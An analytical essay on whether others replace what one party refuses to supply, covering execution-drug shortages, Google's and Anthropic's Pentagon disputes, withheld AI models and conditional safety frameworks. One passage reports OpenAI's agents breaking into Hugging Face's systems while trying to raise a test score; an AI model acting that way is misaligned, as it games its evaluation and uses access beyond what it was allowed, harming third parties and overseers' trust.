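Other countries' ships took over roughly two-thirds of the slave trade that Britain gave up, whereas coal companies did not detectably replace the loans they lost when their banks withdrew. Eight conditions explain most of the differences between such cases, and anyone considering a withdrawal can check them at least roughly beforehand.

### The checklist

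1. Can rivals soon do more at about the same cost? Spare capacity raises the offset. In the UNICEF experiment, traders made nearly every trade that others refused once there was no limit on how much each could trade.
2. Can buyers do without? The offset is lower if they can, as when some people who had bought cigarettes only at CVS stopped buying them altogether.
3. What would it cost the buyer to switch? High switching costs lower the offset, and they helped to keep Turkey from replacing American fighter aircraft with Russian ones.
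4. How many other people have the skill? Scarcity lowers the offset. Norwegian firms that lost their founder showed no sign of recovery four or five years later.
5. Can a replacement copy the knowledge? If not, the offset is lower. American inventors were still producing fewer patents eight years after a close collaborator died.
6. How much time do the substitutes have? More time usually raises the offset. In the model of an oil tax in OECD countries, producers elsewhere made up much more of the lost output by the end of the century than in the short term.
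7. Will the party that withdraws sell its assets or shut them down? A sale pushes the offset towards 100%, and American plants polluted as much under their new owners as before.
8. Will others refuse too? If so, the offset is lower. Coal companies struggled to replace their lenders partly because so many banks had withdrawn.

One severe obstacle can keep the offset near zero even when every other answer favours replacement. Full substitution therefore usually requires favourable answers to nearly all the questions. The exception is the sale of a working asset, which can produce full substitution by itself. People who claim that someone else will do the work tend to answer only the first question, by naming a rival who could do it.

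### The earlier cases compared

The table treats an offset of about 90% or more as full and one below about 25% as little.

| Offset | After about one year | After about ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Polluting plants sold to another company | Polluting plants sold to another company; ordinary workers in small firms; armed drones that the United States would not sell |
| Partial | Ordinary workers in small firms; cigarettes at CVS; oil production | Oil production; Britain's slave trade |
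| Little | Loans to coal companies; founders of young firms; armed drones that the United States would not sell | Founders of young firms |

Some of these placements are judgements, because nobody has calculated an offset for the drones and the studies of founders stop before ten years. The founders' row describes only the firm, whose customers may have gone to a competitor. Star scientists are not in the table because the margin of error in the study of their deaths covers all three rows.

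Except for execution drugs, no case moves down the table toward less substitution over time, which fits the idea that substitutes need time to appear. Execution drugs are a useful test of that idea because they moved down for about a decade.

### What the checklist would have suggested in 2011

In January 2011 Hospira, an American drug company, stopped making the anaesthetic sodium thiopental. The Associated Press' *U.S. company discontinues key death penalty drug* (2011) reports that Hospira had planned to move production to Italy, but could not give Italian officials the proof they wanted that the drug would never be used in executions. Hospira was the only maker with federal approval. The Press Herald reported that all of the 35 states that used lethal injection except Oklahoma relied on thiopental, usually to make the prisoner unconscious before a second drug caused paralysis and a third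 stopped the heart.

Most answers on the checklist pointed to a high offset for executions. Prisons needed only a few dozen doses a year, so one small supplier could serve the whole country. Other sedatives existed, and the methods for making them were not secret. A dose cost very little compared with a death penalty case, so a higher price would not have deterred states.

Three conditions suggested that Hospira's drug would be hard to replace. Hospira was closing its production line and had no buyer for it. Changing the execution drug would require new laws or lengthy procedures in some states, and prisoners could sue. Other companies also seemed likely to refuse. A German minister had urged drug makers not to supply American prisons, and the German Chemical Society told Chemistry World that it fully supported the minister.

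A checklist is easy to fill in once the outcome is known, but in 2011 a fair forecaster would probably have predicted a dip for a year or two while states changed their procedures, then nearly full replacement.

### From thiopental to pentobarbital and midazolam

States had started looking for substitutes before Hospira permanently stopped making thiopental. The company had suspended production in 2009 and blamed a problem with the drug's active ingredient, unrelated to executions, according to Live Science's *Company Ceases Manufacture of Death Penalty Drug*. Arizona and California looked for suppliers abroad, and Nebraska bought thiopental from India, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Update on Lethal Injection* (2011). The ACLU's *Uncle Sam's Drug-Seeking Behavior* reports that six states got drugs from Dream Pharma, a London wholesaler, until Britain banned such sales.

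Oklahoma instead switched to pentobarbital, a related sedative. In December 2010 it became the first state to use the drug in an execution, and every U.S. execution in 2012 used it, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Glossip v. Gross* (2015). Lundbeck, the drug's Danish manufacturer, objected but at first said it had no legal means of controlling how customers used it, according to Scientific American's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma*. By July 2011 the company had found a way to block shipments to prisons.

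European export rules made it harder for another European company to replace Lundbeck. The European Union already banned exports of equipment made for executions, and in December 2011 it began requiring official approval for exports of thiopental, pentobarbital and similar drugs, which hospitals also use. In *Could obstacles to lethal injection lead to an end*, from Washington University in St. Louis, the law professor Rebecca Dresser described the review of each shipment as time-consuming.

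As stocks of pentobarbital ran out, some states switched to another drug and others found a new source of pentobarbital. Florida switched to midazolam, a weaker type of sedative, in October 2013, and Oklahoma and Alabama later did the same. Texas and Georgia kept using pentobarbital but bought it from compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines to order and face lighter federal oversight than manufacturers. Missouri, which had used thiopental, turned to compounded pentobarbital in late 2013. Riley (2017), in *Navigating the new era of assisted suicide and execution drugs*, argues that the companies' refusals pushed states towards unregulated and dangerous sources.

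Local pharmacies are easier to embarrass than multinationals, so states passed laws that hid their suppliers' names. South Carolina executed nobody for 13 years after May 2011, largely because it could not get lethal injection drugs. It passed a secrecy law in 2023, had pentobarbital within months, and has since executed seven people. The refusals had depended partly on publicity, and some suppliers were willing to sell once they could do so anonymously.

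### How many executions went ahead

The yearly figures, except the one for 2026, come from the Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts About the Death Penalty* (2026). Miller and Mesa (2026), in *Map of States With Most Executions*, count 153 executions from the start of 2022 to 20 November 2026, which implies 39 in 2026 by that date. Two more had followed by 5 December.

| Years | Executions in each year | Main developments |
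|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 52, 46 | Thiopental runs short |
| 2011–12 | 43, 43 | States switch to pentobarbital |
| 2013–16 | 39, 35, 28, 20 | Midazolam, compounding pharmacies, secrecy laws |
| 2017–20 | 23, 25, 22, 17 | More companies refuse; federal executions resume in 2020 |
| 2021–23 | 11, 18, 24 | Recovery from the pandemic |
| 2024–25 | 25, 47 | Nitrogen gas and firing squads |
| 2026 | 41 by 5 December | Florida sets a state record |

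If nobody had replaced thiopental, almost all lethal injections would have stopped. The share of expected executions that still took place is therefore a rough estimate of the offset. There were 86 executions in 2011 and 2012, compared with 92 expected at the 2010 rate, so the offset was about 93%.

The estimate for a longer period depends on how many executions there would have been if Hospira had not withdrawn. States and the federal government carried out 373 executions from 2011 to 2024. At the 2010 rate there would have been 644, which gives an offset of 58%. But executions had been falling long before Hospira withdrew, from 98 in 1999 to 46 in 2010, about 6.6% a year. If that decline had continued, there would have been about 400, and the offset would be 93%. For 2016 alone, the offset is 43% using the 2010 rate and about 66% using the continued decline.

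### Separating refusal from other causes

Both methods attribute the whole shortfall in executions to drug companies, but other factors also contributed, so the methods probably understate the offset. In January 2016 the Supreme Court struck down Florida's procedure for imposing death sentences, and Florida executed only one person that year. The pandemic delayed executions in 2020 and 2021. Some governors suspended executions because they opposed them.

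Juries and judges were also imposing fewer death sentences, down from a peak of 325 in 1986 to 49 in 2015 and 23 in 2025. This can explain little of the fall in executions directly, because prisoners put to death in 2026 were executed an average of 28 years after the crime. States had also not run out of prisoners, with about 2,000 people on death row in late 2025, though many still had appeals pending. The fall in sentences is better evidence that support for the death penalty was weakening, which gave officials less reason to work hard to obtain drugs.

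Rulings on the drugs themselves mostly helped the states. Berger (2020), in *Courts, Culture, and the Lethal Injection Stalemate*, notes that the Supreme Court upheld states' injection procedures in 2008, 2015 and 2019, and that courts played only a small part in the decline. In the 2015 case, the Court required prisoners to name a better method that the state could use. Oklahoma's prisoners suggested thiopental or pentobarbital and lost partly because Oklahoma could not get either. The companies' refusal therefore made it easier for a state to defend a more doubtful drug.

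Berger cites a count of twelve states where problems with lethal injection had put executions on hold. The problems included drug shortages and botched executions, and a shortage could lead to a botched execution when a state improvised. In April 2014 Oklahoma stopped its execution of Clayton Lockett after 33 minutes, and he died about ten minutes later. He had received midazolam, a replacement drug, but investigators mainly blamed a badly placed needle, so the case is weak evidence that the drug was at fault.

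Historians of the refusals disagree about who caused them. Gibson and Lain (2015) emphasise European governments, which kept drugs from American prisons by regulating their own companies. Berger thinks this is only part of the explanation, because doctors, investors and drug regulators also got in the way, each for their own professional reasons and seldom in coordination. Italy's demands on Hospira support Gibson and Lain. Pfizer's decision in 2016 to block the use of its drugs in executions fits Berger's account better, since Pfizer is an American company and European export rules didn't apply to its domestic sales. Refusals can spread without any agreement, which matters for the checklist.

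Politics also helps to explain the rebound. Robin Maher, who runs the Death Penalty Information Center, told Axios (*America is seeing an uptick in executions*, 2026) that the 2025 increase reflected pressure from the Trump administration and state officials' willingness to go along with it. Florida carried out 19 of that year's 47 executions. Outside Florida, state and federal executions fell from 45 in 2010 to 28 in 2025, a lasting reduction that isn't visible in the national total. It is unclear how much of that reduction is due to the refusals.

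### Where the checklist worked and where it failed

The checklist would have been right about the first two years, when a similar drug was available and states needed very little of it. It would also have correctly predicted that legal procedures would slow some states down and that further refusals would reduce the offset.

The sixth question suggests that an offset rises over time as substitutes appear, but this one fell after 2012 because more suppliers refused and old stocks expired. A refusal can also spread over time, so a ten-year forecast needs its own answer to the eighth question.

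States also differed in whether they found replacement drugs, and some shortages were partly a choice. Texas, where executions had strong political support, never stopped for long. It carried out 13 in 2015, nearly half the national total. Ohio has executed nobody since 2018. Its governor, Mike DeWine, kept postponing executions and warned that drug companies might stop selling the state medicines for other patients. Berger points out that some states kept finding drugs while others said they could not, and that officials in states with lukewarm support for executions had little incentive to try.

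The checklist's most serious gap is its assumption that a buyer will look for another source of the same thing. The offset for thiopental was close to zero after the foreign supplies ran out, because American prisons abandoned the drug. An analyst who measured only thiopental sales would have concluded that the refusal succeeded completely. But the states wanted to carry out executions, and they could still do so by changing the drug, the number of drugs or the whole method.

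The checklist therefore needs a ninth question: what does the buyer want the product for, and what else would serve that purpose? The offset depends on whether the alternative does the same harm. A power company that burns natural gas because it cannot get coal produces electricity with lower emissions, but a prison that uses lethal gas because it cannot get a sedative still kills the prisoner.

Louisiana is the clearest case of a state switching to an entirely different method of execution. It had struggled to obtain drugs and had not executed anyone since January 2010. In March 2025 it executed a prisoner with nitrogen, which suffocates a person by replacing the oxygen in the air they breathe. Alabama had been the first to do this, in January 2024, almost six years after its legislature approved the method. Nitrogen is a common industrial gas, so a manufacturer's refusal to supply it is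 much harder to enforce than it was for thiopental.

New methods account for only a small part of the recovery, however. Of the 47 executions in 2025, eight used nitrogen or a firing squad and the rest used drugs. All three firing squad executions were in South Carolina, where the prisoners chose that method even though the state had pentobarbital again. Most states replaced one drug with another or found a supplier whose name they could keep secret.

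Changing the method can also bring new legal obstacles. In June 2026 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from executing Jeffery Lee with nitrogen, which a lower court had found cruel and unusual. Alabama obtained a new date and executed Lee by lethal injection in September.

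## AI companies that refused a customer or held back a model

The Pentagon has lost two AI suppliers over how the military might use their products, Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026. Both times, other companies took over the work. AI companies have also kept finished models from the public while rivals caught up. These cases test a claim made by several of the companies, that a company that held back alone would achieve little because others would carry on.

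### What the companies claim

Anthropic's constitution for Claude starts from the possibility that powerful AI is coming regardless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the ...". Humanity loses the benefits only if nobody else builds the technology, whereas the second outcome requires authoritarian powers to build it. Both outcomes also seem to assume that every company in the democratic countries stops. If Anthropic alone closed, its nearest replacements would be OpenAI and Google.

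According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one lab would change who leads the field but wouldn't create the wider deliberation the company thinks is necessary. It said a credible slowdown would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. This argument leaves open whether a pause by one lab would also delay powerful AI.

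In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They wrote that each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". The 1,386 signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

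Their sentence is about what a company would lose by slowing down, not about how much of the missing work others would do. A company can be under strong pressure to continue even if its exit would delay the whole field by a year. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave another reason for signing, that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination". The ten engineers in the earlier example lacked this kind of information about each other.

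Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, commented that nobody is willing to stop alone. Companies have briefly done so, though. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for anyone else to do the same.

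### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Most frontier labs publish a safety framework that sets out what precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the thirteen frameworks then available in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. At least six allowed the company, to some extent, to judge its model's risk relative to what competitors had already released. The table shows these clauses from three companies, with Anthropic's before and after a major revision.

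| Framework | What rivals would have to do | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, if it announces this, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Offer the public similar models with weaker security | Adjust the security level it recommends |
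| Anthropic, May 2025 | Reach a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and urging the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Carry on without strong safeguards | Fall short of the standards it recommends for the whole industry |

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an implied commitment to pause if it could not keep the risks of its models acceptably low. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would decide how fast the field moves, and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer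 reported.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old policy promised strong future safeguards but let the company weaken them if rivals did not match them. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises less but will do more if rivals do too, or if it has a clear lead. The change was therefore smaller than it looked, and it did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

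Anthropic has promised to delay in some cases where it has a clear lead. The promise applies once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong case that its model is safe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This fits the race with a fixed order, where only the leader's delay changes the date.

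However, Anthropic has to judge how close its rivals are. If AI researchers overestimate their rivals, as the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey did, Anthropic will seldom find the clear evidence its promise requires.

If Anthropic wants to go ahead despite a high level of risk, on the grounds that rivals pose much of that risk anyway, its own rules require it to publish what it knows about their capabilities and safeguards and how this affected its decision. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve if the argument plays a major role. The demand for evidence resembles the Denver court's in the Wyoming coal case, except that Anthropic chooses and assesses the evidence itself.

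### When a rival's weak safeguards are a poor excuse

A company that lowers its safeguards because a rival has none is assuming that the people its safeguards block would use the rival's model instead. If its filters stop 100 people a year from getting help with a weapon, and 70 of them turn to a rival's unprotected model, the offset is 70%. The filters still stop the other 30, and would be useless only if all 100 switched.

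Williams and colleagues write that full substitution in such a case would require the people seeking help to know that the rival's model could give it, to be able to switch easily, and to gain nothing from using both models together. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because two models often have different strengths.

The excuse that someone else will do it is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people using it, and a rival's careless chatbot does nothing to protect this company's customers. A second careless developer may also add to the risk of losing control of an AI system. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 2%.

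A company may also be wrong about its rival. OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation before it lowers its safeguards, but competitors keep many of theirs secret, and companies have difficulty measuring even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed one of the company's own thresholds. If several companies tie their safeguards to those of the least careful competitor, one company that weakens its safeguards, even by mistake, could lead the rest to do the same, and each could truthfully say that the others had weakened theirs.

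### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software find vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage, a job analysts had been doing by eye. Google worked on it under a subcontract reported to be worth at least $9 million. About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

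Other companies quickly replaced Google on Maven. The Intercept reported in March 2019 that Anduril, a young defence company, had won work on the project. That December, Business Insider reported that the data analysis company Palantir had taken over from Google. Forbes later found that Microsoft and Amazon had received Maven subcontracts together worth about $50 million. Google had given nine months' notice, so the Pentagon may never have been without a supplier. Any gap seems to have lasted several months at most.

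The offset in quantity was therefore close to 100% within about a year. The $50 million is not evidence of a higher offset, because the programme was growing and Google had expected its own share to grow too. It is not publicly known whether the new software was as good as Google's would have been. Google had some of the world's best image-recognition researchers, so Maven may have improved more slowly without them.

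The American military has since used the system for targeting as well as for watching video. A military official told Bloomberg in 2024 that it had helped identify targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. McNamee, citing The Washington Post, writes that Palantir's version provided real-time targeting and ranked targets by priority in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. Newsweek reported that it helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

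Google had said in 2018 that its work was for non-offensive uses only, so the terms changed after it left. But Google probably couldn't have held the Pentagon to that limit for eight years, and probably wouldn't have wanted to. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. By that July it was one of four companies with new Pentagon AI contracts, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

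### Anthropic and the Pentagon fall out

Anthropic had gone further into the military's systems than the other three. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that Anthropic worked with Palantir and Amazon to make Claude the first frontier model on classified government networks. Palantir, which had replaced Google on Maven, built Claude into the system and so came to rely on Anthropic.

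Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from the later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

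Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported on 27 February that President Trump had ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon contract at stake was worth up to $200 million. The supply-chain label, usually applied to companies from hostile countries, in practice bars defence contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

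Unlike Google, which withdrew, Anthropic refused two uses and wanted to keep supplying everything else, but the Pentagon ended the rest. The offset should therefore be calculated separately for the two refused uses and for the ordinary work Claude had already been doing, such as summarising intelligence.

### Seven months to replace Claude

The Pentagon found substitutes for the ordinary work, but not immediately. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said on 17 March it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use for the war with Iran. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

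On 10 September, a week after the 180 days ran out, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic, and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By mid-October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, was saying that Claude had "already been replaced" (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The offset for ordinary work thus reached roughly 90% after six months and close to 100% after seven.

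Most of the delay came from the work of switching, since all three rivals already had Pentagon contracts and working products. Engineers had to remove Claude from one system at a time, and each replacement had to pass security reviews before it could handle classified data. An expert told Scientific American that installing even Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months". Users also had to learn what kinds of mistakes each new model makes.

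There was a similar delay on a separate portal for unclassified work. Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be available there in early July. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that it arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing.

The Pentagon, however, kept using Claude until the substitutes were ready. Two sources told The Washington Post that the military would keep using it in Iran until then. If Anthropic had switched Claude off on 27 February, and the government had been unable to force it to continue, the offset for classified work in the first month would probably have been near zero. The seven-month figure describes a customer that changed suppliers at its own pace, and a sudden refusal would have disrupted its work much more.

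There is little reliable evidence on whether the replacements are as good. Michael said that soldiers using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Sankar said there had been no operational impact. Both had reasons to play down the loss, since Michael represents one side of the dispute and Sankar's company, Palantir, sells Maven. Another official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the unclassified portal, which cannot run AI agents or read email, so this is not a fair comparison of the models.

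### The two uses that Anthropic refused

It is much harder to say whether anyone has supplied AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons in Anthropic's place. The Pentagon said during the dispute that it did not intend to use AI for either, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). If that is true, Anthropic's refusal withheld nothing the Pentagon wanted, so there was nothing for another supplier to replace. Otherwise, the answer depends on what the other suppliers allow.

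Altman said on the day of the deadline that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but said existing law, the contract and its own technical controls would still prevent the two uses. Anthropic had wanted a contractual ban that did not depend on how the government read the law. The Pentagon therefore got a substitute on terms it preferred, though outsiders cannot tell whether those terms have changed what it does.

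The dispute may have made later refusals less likely and less effective. Seventeen former national security officials, including Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, argued in a court brief that the designation was retaliation and a warning to other contractors and AI companies, Vincent reported. A company that sees a rival lose a $200 million contract and much of its business with defence firms has less reason to set its own conditions.

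The Pentagon has also made a refusal by any one AI company less disruptive. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it, and the department now uses several. If OpenAI objected to some use next year, Grok and Google's Gemini would already be in place, and switching might take days instead of months. Pakistan drew the same lesson from American arms suspensions and turned to China.

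Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic is still fighting it in court. In August a federal judge in California found the designation under one law to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and Morse wrote on 20 November that the court probably would (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Even if Anthropic wins, it will have to compete with the suppliers that have replaced it.

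### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software first. The company expected such abilities to spread eventually, so the benefit of holding the model back depended on how much time defenders would get before another company offered something similar to everyone.

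By one measure they got 16 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found GPT-5.5's hacking ability comparable to Mythos Preview's. The institute gave each model ten attempts to break into a simulated company network and take it over. Mythos Preview succeeded three times and GPT-5.5 twice, a difference that could easily be chance.

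Another measure suggests a longer gap. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in turning software flaws into working attacks, though its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. On that trend, other models would have caught up around November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of that month, and the UK institute found that it could break into a much better defended network. Another company therefore took between two weeks and seven months to offer the public a comparable model, depending on the skill compared.

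OpenAI must have been training GPT-5.5 before Anthropic's announcement, so it was not stepping in to fill a gap. It would presumably have released the model on about the same day if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview too. Holding Mythos Preview back gave defenders only as much extra time as Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Anthropic's own release of a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June could also have ended that gain sooner.

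However, OpenAI fitted GPT-5.5 with filters against malicious hacking, and Anthropic made Fable 5 pass some requests to a weaker model. A criminal who wanted the full ability still had to get past these safeguards, so the offset for unprotected hacking ability was lower than the test scores imply. A closer substitute would be an equally capable model that anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards. The best downloadable models are some months behind.

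### The Claude that came before ChatGPT

Anthropic had held back a model once before. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it wrote that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic explained that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed by then.

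The substitute therefore took between six and nine months to arrive. It gained an estimated 100 million users within two months. Claude might never have attracted so many, because Anthropic was then a small company that few people had heard of. An early release of Claude might have started the chatbot boom or passed almost unnoticed.

If an earlier release by Anthropic would have started the boom, its restraint delayed the boom by at most about nine months and let OpenAI decide when it began. ChatGPT's success led Google to rush out its own chatbot and drew investors to the whole field, including Anthropic. A company that waits may therefore gain some time for everyone and then face a faster race. Counting the months before the substitute appeared does not measure that later acceleration.

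## How long a frontier lab's exit would delay AI

Anthropic held back two finished models but went on training new ones. A lab that left the field would also take away everything it would have built later. In November 2026 bloggers argued over whether one lab should leave. Scott Alexander criticised a position he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), which holds that a company that fears catastrophe must stop even if it expects the race to go on without it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks SURA's supporters rely on several beliefs, including that racing uses up valuable time. That is true of a particular lab only if its exit would noticeably delay AI.

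No frontier lab has left the field, so nobody has measured how long an exit would delay AI. An estimate has to start from the lab's lead over its rivals, then allow for what those rivals learn from the lab and for what happens to its chips, staff and customers.

### The lead between Anthropic and OpenAI

In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The ranking doesn't show how many months separate the two models, but dividing the gap between their scores by the rate at which the best score has been rising gives a rough estimate.

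On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, the best models scored under 1% in March 2026. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard setup, according to two of Mowshowitz's reviews, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The best score had risen by about ten points a month, so Anthropic's lead of nearly nine points was worth a little under a month. (Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, which is no basis for a comparison with Claude.)

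The Remote Labor Index suggests a longer lead. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had doubled roughly every three months, so a score twice as high is a lead of about three months. But OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra days later, and Anthropic's own previous model, Opus 5.5, had also scored about 21%. A lead is widest on release day and shrinks when the rival's next model comes out.

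Anthropic and OpenAI have taken turns standing out in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, Anthropic with Mythos Preview in April and OpenAI with its Astra models in tests the institute reported in December.

All these scores compare models that the companies chose to show to outsiders, so a company with a much better private model could look level with its rivals or behind them. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no model should help to build its successor until the public has used it for at least 90 days. The proposal is meant to make AI safer, but it would also make leads easier to see.

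Leads could also change before the capability that matters arrives. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous critique, expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when it reaches the most capable AI it can still control. Given this estimate, the test scores, and Amodei's remark that the companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a lead of two weeks to four months is a reasonable assumption. If nothing else changed, the leader's exit would delay AI by that long.

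### How far behind the Chinese models are

If the three leading American labs all left, their replacement might be another American company or a Chinese one. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones have stayed in much the same range. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, put the gap at three to six months. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, says American models are "at least several months ahead". State of AI, which tracks a prediction that a Chinese lab will top a major leaderboard, puts the remaining gap at roughly one release cycle. It found Chinese models in the top five of one popular leaderboard but never securely in first place.

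The Business Times (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. This implies that Moonshot now puts out a major release about every six months.

A Chinese lab that is six months behind might need much longer than six months to take the lead, because it has far less computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the total computing power of Huawei's chips at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thinks stricter export controls could stretch the American lead to 12–24 months. It was lobbying for those controls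 and competes with the Chinese labs, so it had reasons to stress their dependence on American chips, but Moonshot's reported fears are also evidence of that dependence.

### Two labs, the same theorems

Open problems in mathematics provide another check on how close the labs are to each other. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that any method for solving a logic problem called 3-SAT has a running time that grows exponentially. Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), dates its core algorithm to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release, so that release cannot have prompted the algorithm.

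The same thing happened four weeks later with VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). If either company had not existed, both results would probably still have come within days or weeks of their actual dates. The two companies are much closer substitutes than most of the scientists in the studies of simultaneous discovery.

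Some results have come from only one lab, though. Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, and OpenAI announced the exact exponent of matrix multiplication four days later, but neither lab announced a result matching the other's. The rival may have been weeks or years away, and it has little reason to finish its own proof once another is public. Mathematics may also make the labs look more alike than they are, since a computer can check a proof and so help to train a model to find one. A computer can't check in the same way whether a lab has chosen the right expensive experiment to run next, and a lab's lead may depend more on those choices.

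### What followers take from leaders

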